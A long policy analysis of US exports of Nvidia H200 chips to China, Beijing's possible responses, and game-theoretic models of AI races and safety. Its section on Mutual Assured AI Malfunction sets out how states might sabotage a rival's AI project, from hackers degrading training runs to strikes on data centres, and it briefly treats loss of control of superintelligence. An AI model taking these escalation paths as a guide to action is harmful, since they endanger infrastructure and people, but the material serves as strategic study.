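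Another possible explanation is that companies that could rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay in advance for H200s. The November 2026 rule on rented computing should help to separate these explanations. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips in 2027 and still don't order H200s, Beijing's pressure is probably the reason.

### What a sale would add and earn

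Researchers estimate that the January rule allows exports of 890,000 to one million chips. A rough calculation using the lower figure shows what the chips would do for China and Nvidia.

The H200 has nearly the same design as the H100 but more and faster memory, so one H200 counts as one H100 in arithmetic performance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled computing, which it says would be about a third of China's total. That total was therefore about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

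increase in China's computing power = 890,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = about 45 per cent

sales = 890,000 × $27,000 = about $24 billion

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, equivalent to $463 billion a year. The Chinese sales would add about 5 per cent to that, or 4 per cent if the government's 25 per cent were deducted from Nvidia's revenue from those sales. The table repeats the calculation for the chips Nvidia probably shipped in the October quarter and for the orders of December 2025. It assumes that the $2.4 billion was all for H200s at the reported price.

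| | H200s | Added to China's computing power | Sales | Share of Nvidia's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October quarter of 2026 | 89,000 | 4% | $2.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Estimated export cap | 890,000 | 45% | $24 billion | 5% |
| Orders of December 2025 | 2,000,000 | 100% | $54 billion | 12% |

The percentages for China are rough because Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling has a wide range and China has added chips since 2025. The percentages also understate how much the H200 would help Chinese companies serve their customers, because they leave out its faster memory.

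Critics often give much higher numbers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. The Institute for Progress calculates that a million would be about four times what China could make that year. The second figure, and presumably the first, compares the sales with one year's new supply, while the table compares them with everything China already has. New supply better indicates how fast China can expand, but the total is more useful for judging what its labs could do once the chips arrived.

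These numbers weaken the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The argument was stronger in the financial year that ended in January 2025, when China provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In the October quarter of 2026, sales to China were 2 per cent of revenue. Nvidia wasn't short of money for designing chips that quarter, since it spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research, and also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, almost 12 times what it earned from licensed sales to China.

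Even the 5 per cent may overstate Nvidia's gain. If its factories are already at full capacity, a chip made for China replaces one that an American company would have bought. Nvidia says its H200 exports don't affect American customers, but the blogger thezvi, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, doubts that the sales would benefit even Nvidia.

### How far sales narrow the lead

Critics of the sales base their case on the same chip shortage that the sellers hope to exploit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, calls export controls on AI chips the only US policy capable of slowing China's AI. It argues that allowing H200 exports ends the US policy since 2022 of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Selling older chips and raising the limit as new ones appear would bring back the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan gave up.

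The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, and also because the result depends on how far developers learn to use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The January rule ruled out unrestricted sales, and shipments in the October quarter were tiny by comparison.

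ITIF replies that the H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip, so selling it doesn't squander the American advantage. This reply was weak in late 2025. The Institute for Progress found that Blackwell clusters were only about 1.5 times better for training, so a Chinese lab could match an American supercomputer by spending 50 per cent more. The reply is getting stronger, because Nvidia has begun to ship its Rubin chips and the H200 is now two generations behind. Officials who approve older chips should therefore consider how much computing a buyer gets for its money as well as the age of the design.

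The number of chips Washington sells matters more than whether it sells any, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues in contrasting a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with several million. It also argues that an advantage in computing compounds, because more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue for research. The chips in the October quarter probably made little difference to the lead. The full 890,000 would shorten it noticeably, though probably by fewer months than the critics' ratios imply, because returns to computing diminish. With that many chips, Chinese companies could run many more copies of their existing models and do more experiments, which would ease the shortage that Alibaba's Justin Lin described.

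IAPS thinks American officials can't realistically control who uses an H200 in China or for what purpose, so the sales will also help prohibited military users. According to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling'*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the Pentagon had already linked some of the approved buyers to China's military.

### Whether dependence lasts

The dependence argument holds only if Chinese companies keep buying American chips when they have a choice, and if Beijing lets them. The first condition appears to hold. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after trying to train on Huawei's chips, and Chinese companies rushed to order Nvidia's H200. The New York Times opinion piece *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance* cites both as evidence that the American advantage is real.

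The second condition has failed twice, with the H20 and with the H200. Beijing can also allow imports but require companies to buy domestic chips alongside them, which is more awkward for the sellers than a complete refusal. In January 2026 it was working out how many domestic chips a company had to buy with its H200s. Under such a quota, Nvidia supplies what Huawei can't, Huawei keeps its guaranteed customers, and China gets the computing power without much of the dependence.

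Sellers can fairly argue that American bans led Beijing to act this way. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But China's dependence helps Washington mainly by letting it threaten to stop selling, and a customer who has seen that threat carried out will look for another supplier. Although the H20 ban of April 2025 lasted only three months, it showed Chinese buyers that Washington could cut them off again. Washington could reassure them by promising never to do so, but it would then lose the leverage their dependence provides.

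The number of chips sold is also a problem for the argument. A few tens of thousands would do little harm to the US lead, but they wouldn't keep an industry of China's size using CUDA. Enough chips to do that would raise China's computing power substantially. Sellers could answer that Chinese labs don't need many new chips to keep using CUDA, since most already use it on hardware they have bought, rented or smuggled. That is probably true, but it means much of the dependence exists without new sales.

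Huawei's small output also weakens Sacks's argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that even if Huawei makes four million AI chips in 2027, their total computing power will be only 2 per cent of that of Nvidia's output, so Huawei could hardly take over the Chinese market. Selling Nvidia chips to China could even free some of Huawei's chips for export to the countries where Sacks feared its competition.

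The best remaining argument for selling is that an open offer forces Beijing into a difficult choice between letting its labs buy American chips and making them work with worse ones. In 2026 it seems to have mostly chosen the second, which left its AI companies with less computing power even though the US imposed no new ban. But Washington can't count on that choice, because Beijing could lift its objections at any time, and the Commerce Department has been willing to license several hundred thousand chips. A government that wants to protect the lead would be safer setting its own low cap on chip sales.

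### Who gains

Nvidia and AMD gain from sales, and so do the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Huawei gains from a ban, whichever government imposes it. The US government would receive about $6 billion from its 25 per cent share of sales of 890,000 H200s. That is a small sum for Washington, but it is odd for a government to take a commission on goods it restricts on national security grounds.

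Inside the Trump administration, the quarrel between Treasury and Commerce is partly about who decides. Lutnick favours chip sales, and his department issues the licences. In January 2026 he called Huang a "national treasure" on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, and said he had promised Huang easy access to the president. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* that a Commerce spokesperson denied the confrontation took place. By 20 November Bessent was playing down the split and saying everyone was following Trump's instructions.

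A scandal at Nvidia has weakened chip sellers politically. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump pressed for his return. US officials have accused Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang admits the affair but doesn't believe he gave her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The scandal doesn't affect whether selling H200s is wise, but it has turned Congress's attention to the licences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports. Lutnick has agreed to answer senators' questions in private on 17 December. Officials will find it harder to approve large sales while this scrutiny continues.

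American AI labs, by contrast, have a commercial interest in export controls, which keep their Chinese rivals short of chips and may leave more for the labs to buy. Safety rules could help them too. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, considers Dario Amodei's proposals for pacing AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A newcomer would have to start paying for this before it had much revenue, while Anthropic would hardly have to change. Chinese state media more broadly accuse Washington and American companies of restricting technology to protect a monopoly, though Beijing also protects Huawei from competition.

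Nearly everyone discussed here has a financial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Some of them contradict one another about whether a given sale narrows the lead, so at least one of them must be right. Huang would profit from H200 exports even if the dependence argument were sound, and Anthropic would profit from a ban even if its fears about China were fully justified. Readers can use a speaker's interest to judge which evidence the speaker is likely to leave out and which claims someone else needs to check.

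This matters most for claims that outsiders can't easily check. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he told senators he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him as saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He may have been sincere both times, but Nvidia had little commercial reason to look hard for smuggling by its own customers. The company's accounts are more reliable, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. They show record revenue in a quarter when licensed sales to China made up only 2 per cent of the total.

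## How China may respond to an American lead

Whether a larger lead makes the United States safer, as chip sellers and their critics both assume, depends on how China reacts. If Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI will soon leave them defenceless, they may speed up their own programme, cut off materials that American industry needs, or even attack American data centres.

### The security dilemma

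A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI makes the problem worse because governments can count a rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities. Two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. If one has secretly hacked the other, the victim may also overrate its own strength in a crisis.

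In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the choice between racing to superintelligence and holding back as a game. The table uses their numbers. The first figure in each cell is the result for the United States, and the second is for China. Higher figures are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

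If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If p is the chance that China holds back, the expected American payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one in nine (about 11 per cent).

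Now suppose each country expects the winner to take everything. Racing alone is worth 12 and being left behind is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the result is worth an average of (12 − 10) ÷ 2 = 1 to each.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | −10, 12 |
| US races | 12, −10 | 1, 1 |

Racing is now better for the United States whatever China does, because it gets 12 rather than 10 if China holds back, and 1 rather than −10 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 10 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because either would gain by breaking its word.

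Katzke and Futerman prefer the first table because they think even the winner of a race would gain very little. But they also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, which fits badly with a table that scores it only one point below a race. If we change only that score, from 0 to −10, the United States needs to be 58 per cent sure of Chinese restraint instead of 11 per cent. Their conclusion that imperfect verification would be enough therefore depends heavily on how much each government fears being left behind.

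### The Manhattan Trap

The paper's title refers to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if the two beliefs behind such a race are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

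The first belief is true only if superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, and only if it can defeat nuclear deterrence. But if American officials hold this belief, Chinese officials can too, and they would then see an American project as a threat to China's survival. They might attack it before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries behind in the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

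Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States gains little, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. The United States could escape this dilemma if Beijing didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no rival to race. It could try to hide the project, but it would also have to hide the enormous data centres, power supply and researchers. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Even a project that escaped attack might lose control of its AI or give a few Americans unchecked power at home.

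This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs and wants a decisive lead. It is much weaker against someone who wants a few months to repair software. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop something that seems harmless. They are less sure what would happen if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

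Understanding the danger of superintelligence may not be enough to stop a race to build it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally bad, so it goes ahead. For restraint to make sense, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

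### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that a state would sabotage a rival that was close to dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side dares to strike first. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

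*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trailing in AI won't wait to see whether its rival can control a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the machine may threaten everyone. The trailing state can begin by spying, then use bribed insiders or hackers to degrade the rival's training runs. Next it can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and a wider conflict are the last resorts.

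The leading country can't easily protect its AI project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and would push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this doesn't try for dominance, because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They also oppose fortifying data centres, for the same reason that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972: to keep each side vulnerable to the other.

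*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea as past examples of such sabotage. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. In a closer parallel, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

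Critics doubt that a trailing state would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers often can't predict what their next model can do, so a foreign intelligence service would have even more trouble.

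Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that fully automated AI research is a usable red line. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. They add that a red line can work even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

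Hendrycks and colleagues are right that deterrence can survive some vagueness, but their red line, fully automated AI research, may be too hard to detect. By early 2026 AI was already doing most of Anthropic's programming, and there is no obvious point at which that becomes fully automated research. Inspectors could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten sabotage over a line it needs inspectors to detect.

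Sabotage might also fail. Developers can spread their computing over many sites, rebuild what they lose and restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, sabotage slows AI projects but doesn't stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development still depends on huge, visible data centres, poorly guarded companies and a fragile supply chain. They think sabotage would be useful even if it only caused delay, since a rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. That is plausible, but a government might accept the delay and keep racing. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state has little reason to stop its programme voluntarily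 if sabotage would only delay it.

Fear of escalation could also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might accept a risk of being dominated later rather than risk nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without their proposals, which at least give each government some warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry most about AI projects becoming very hard to hack or infiltrate. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone. This is awkward for supporters of an American lead, who need American companies to keep Chinese spies out.

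*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as an example of hype about military AI. Delaney takes the idea more seriously in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is a real possibility, though not the default outcome.

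### When sabotage would pay

A simple rule shows what a trailing state would have to weigh. Sabotage is better than waiting when

chance of domination × share of that chance that sabotage removes × loss if dominated > cost of acting

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The trailing state loses 100 if it is dominated. A cyberattack halves the chance of domination and brings a loss of 5, for example from sanctions. A missile strike cuts the chance by three-quarters but brings a loss of 40, equivalent to a 40 per cent risk of a war as bad as domination. The table shows the net gain from each attack.

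| Situation | Chance of domination | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has a modest lead | 4% | −3 | −37 | Wait |
| Rival has automated its AI research | 40% | 15 | −10 | Cyberattack |
| Rival is close to superintelligence | 80% | 35 | 20 | Cyberattack |
| The same, but a cyberattack removes only a tenth of the chance | 80% | 3 | 20 | Missile strike |

With these numbers, a cyberattack is worthwhile once the chance of domination exceeds 10 per cent. The trailing state prefers missiles only when the leader has secured its data centres against hacking, the danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

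Reassurance could matter as much as defence. If China trusted the United States not to overthrow the Chinese government, and so expected to lose only 50, it would do best to wait even in the last case. Delaney advises anyone who prefers an American lead to work on such assurances, but doubts that a promise made now could bind a country that nobody could later resist. Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991", which Katzke and Futerman quote, surely did not reassure Beijing.

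The calculation leaves out theft. If China can steal American models, or stay only six or seven months behind them, its chance of being dominated stays low and it has little reason to attack. Copying is also much closer to what Chinese labs do today.

### Minerals and domestic chips

China's known responses to American pressure have been mostly economic. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average global share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

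Beijing first used rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for magnets, electronics and fighter jets, to respond to Trump's tariffs. In April 2025 it put controls on seven of them, Liu (2025) reported in *China tightens rare earth export curbs*. American carmakers faced shortages within weeks. Analysts think this helped get Trump to negotiate, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*.

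China's October 2025 controls were more directly about AI. They followed an American decision to extend restrictions on some Chinese technology companies to their subsidiaries. China added five more rare earths to its control list and required foreign companies to obtain licences to supply rare earths produced in China or processed with Chinese technology. According to Liu (2025), in *Xi reignites tensions ahead of Trump meeting with dramatic curbs*, China would in principle refuse licences for military uses, and would decide case by case on licences for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The rules resemble America's foreign direct product rule, which also covers goods made abroad.

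Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. It relied partly on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). American officials soon complained that Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly.

Beijing used the trade truce to prepare for its end. In November 2025 it told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips. The next month it required chipmakers to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment when adding capacity, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). In April 2026 new regulations gave officials wide powers to punish foreign companies they accuse of discriminating against Chinese supply chains.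 Joe Mazur of Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing, described the approach as "if you want peace, prepare for war", NDTV reports.

In Beijing's view, the American rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing broke the bargain. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. The day after the rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent during the day, while shares in SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent as investors bet on more demand for domestic chips.

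A week later Beijing showed restraint by extending the suspension of its minerals ban. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that the extension lasts only two months, whereas the previous suspension lasted a year. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and advised Beijing not to reimpose controls on rare earths because that would wreck the truce. The short extension lets Beijing threaten to resume the ban soon after a new Congress takes office in January, when William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls.

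China's control over minerals may also weaken if China uses it too often, because every threat gives Americans another reason to build their own supply, just as chip controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Trump claimed in November that the United States would have everything it needed within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, though that is very optimistic given China's share of refining.

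Chinese leaders have reacted to tariffs and to the loss of goods they wanted to buy, but these reactions don't show that they fear a decisive American lead. Containment seems to provoke Beijing more than the lead does, so American spending on domestic research or power stations would probably bring less retaliation than another chip export control.

### Taiwan

Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is quoted in The Business Times as saying that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan". The two issues are connected because much of the American lead depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

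Taiwan's chip factories give China a way to hurt American AI without attacking the United States. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* counts the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. A blockade of Taiwan could keep new chips from American data centres, and Beijing might think it less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than a missile strike on the United States. Export controls on chips also give China less reason for restraint, since it loses less from a halt in production if it can't buy the best chips anyway.

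But a blockade wouldn't disable the chips Americans already own, so American models would probably stay ahead for some time. China would suffer too, because it rents and smuggles chips made by TSMC, and it would struggle to run captured factories without foreign machines and parts. AI is therefore more likely to raise the stakes of a conflict over Taiwan than to start one. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

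Hendrycks and colleagues want more chip factories in the United States to reduce American dependence on Taiwanese chips. The factories would make a blockade of Taiwan less effective, but they take years to build, and Taiwan might fear that the United States would have less reason to defend it.

### Whether a clear lead is safer than parity

Supporters of a lead can argue that parity is more dangerous. If two countries are nearly equal and neither can measure the other's AI, both may expect to win a war. A clear lead would make that mistake less likely. A country far behind would also have less hope of winning a race, while the leader could slow down for safety without losing its lead.

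Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could protect such a lead by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centres, and making it difficult for China to judge how far American projects had advanced. They call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

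That possibility also makes the strategy dangerous. Deterrence works only if the weaker country expects to be reasonably safe as long as it does nothing. A country that is six months behind can expect this if it still has a reliable nuclear deterrent, but not if it thinks that deterrent will soon be useless. Secrecy would encourage its leaders to assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

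The Cold War gives mixed evidence. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't go to war with the Soviet Union, though Soviet spies stole secrets that helped end the monopoly. In 1962 the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads, but this didn't stop Moscow from putting missiles in Cuba. The two countries agreed to limit missile defences only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

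The size of the lead may matter less than whether it is about to grow. Today's fairly steady lead of about seven months leaves China's nuclear forces intact, so it gives Beijing little reason to attack. If automated research made AI progress much faster, the same seven months could become a decisive advantage, and Beijing would have far more reason to act. Parity would be dangerous then too, because each country could hope to pull ahead first. The argument that a lead deters is therefore most convincing for a modest, steady lead. To keep such a lead from looking like a bid for dominance, Washington would have to convince Beijing that China's nuclear deterrent was still safe, which would be hard while the US was hiding its most advanced AI projects.

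## What competition does to safety

Even if China never attacks an American AI project, competition could make the project more dangerous. Testing a model and fixing its faults take time, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has less time for both. Supporters of a lead conclude that the United States should get far enough ahead to have time for this work. Their opponents reply that the effort to get ahead uses up the time needed for it.

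Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and resources away from alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They also think a race would encourage secrecy, making the risks harder to debate in public. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that racing ahead often speeds up competitors too, so the leader may gain less time than it expected.

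### Lead and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model that can represent both arguments. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

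A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the other team winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only when

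s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

The case for a lead is that, with e = 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. But containment may also make the rival more hostile, and the table shows the effect of that hostility.

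| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Containment doubles the lead only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Containment doubles the lead and enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Containment doubles enmity but adds only half to the lead | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Talks halve enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the model, containment makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. Talks that halve enmity do as much good as controls that double the lead. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so a government can't use the model to choose a policy, but the model does show that comparing policies requires estimating their effect on enmity as well as on the lead.

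Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about safety levels and competition that unfolds gradually. Two other simplifications matter more for American policy. In the model, winning by a wide margin is no better than winning narrowly, so the leader gives up its whole lead to improve safety, whereas a government that wants "as large of a lead as possible" would give up none of it. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a lab half a year behind can still lose control of a dangerous AI.

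### Luck, laggards and restraint

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions to win. For two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know everything.

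This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two countries have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a country's odds of winning more. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. Otherwise it reduces the danger, because countries that find they are far apart compete less.

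During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress, which turned out to be slight. An American government that overestimates China's progress in AI could also put speed ahead of safety.

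*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a larger lead can increase the danger. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far less capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a wide lead is safer. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard will gamble on using the technology before it is safe in order to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. China is close by most measures, so the effect of a somewhat larger lead depends heavily on how hostile relations become.

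Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for similar behaviour in people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who were ahead tended to play safer, and those who fell behind took more risks.

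The evidence that falling behind has this effect is weak, though. It came from an exploratory analysis run after the experiment's main hypotheses had failed, and the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Players' tendency to copy an opponent's recklessness was a more robust finding, which suggests that one careless developer can make others careless too.

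A shared danger can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Disaster can strike once the leading firm passes safety research, and λ measures how likely disaster is if both firms race.

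- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm can rely on the other to keep pace with safety research, and both race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

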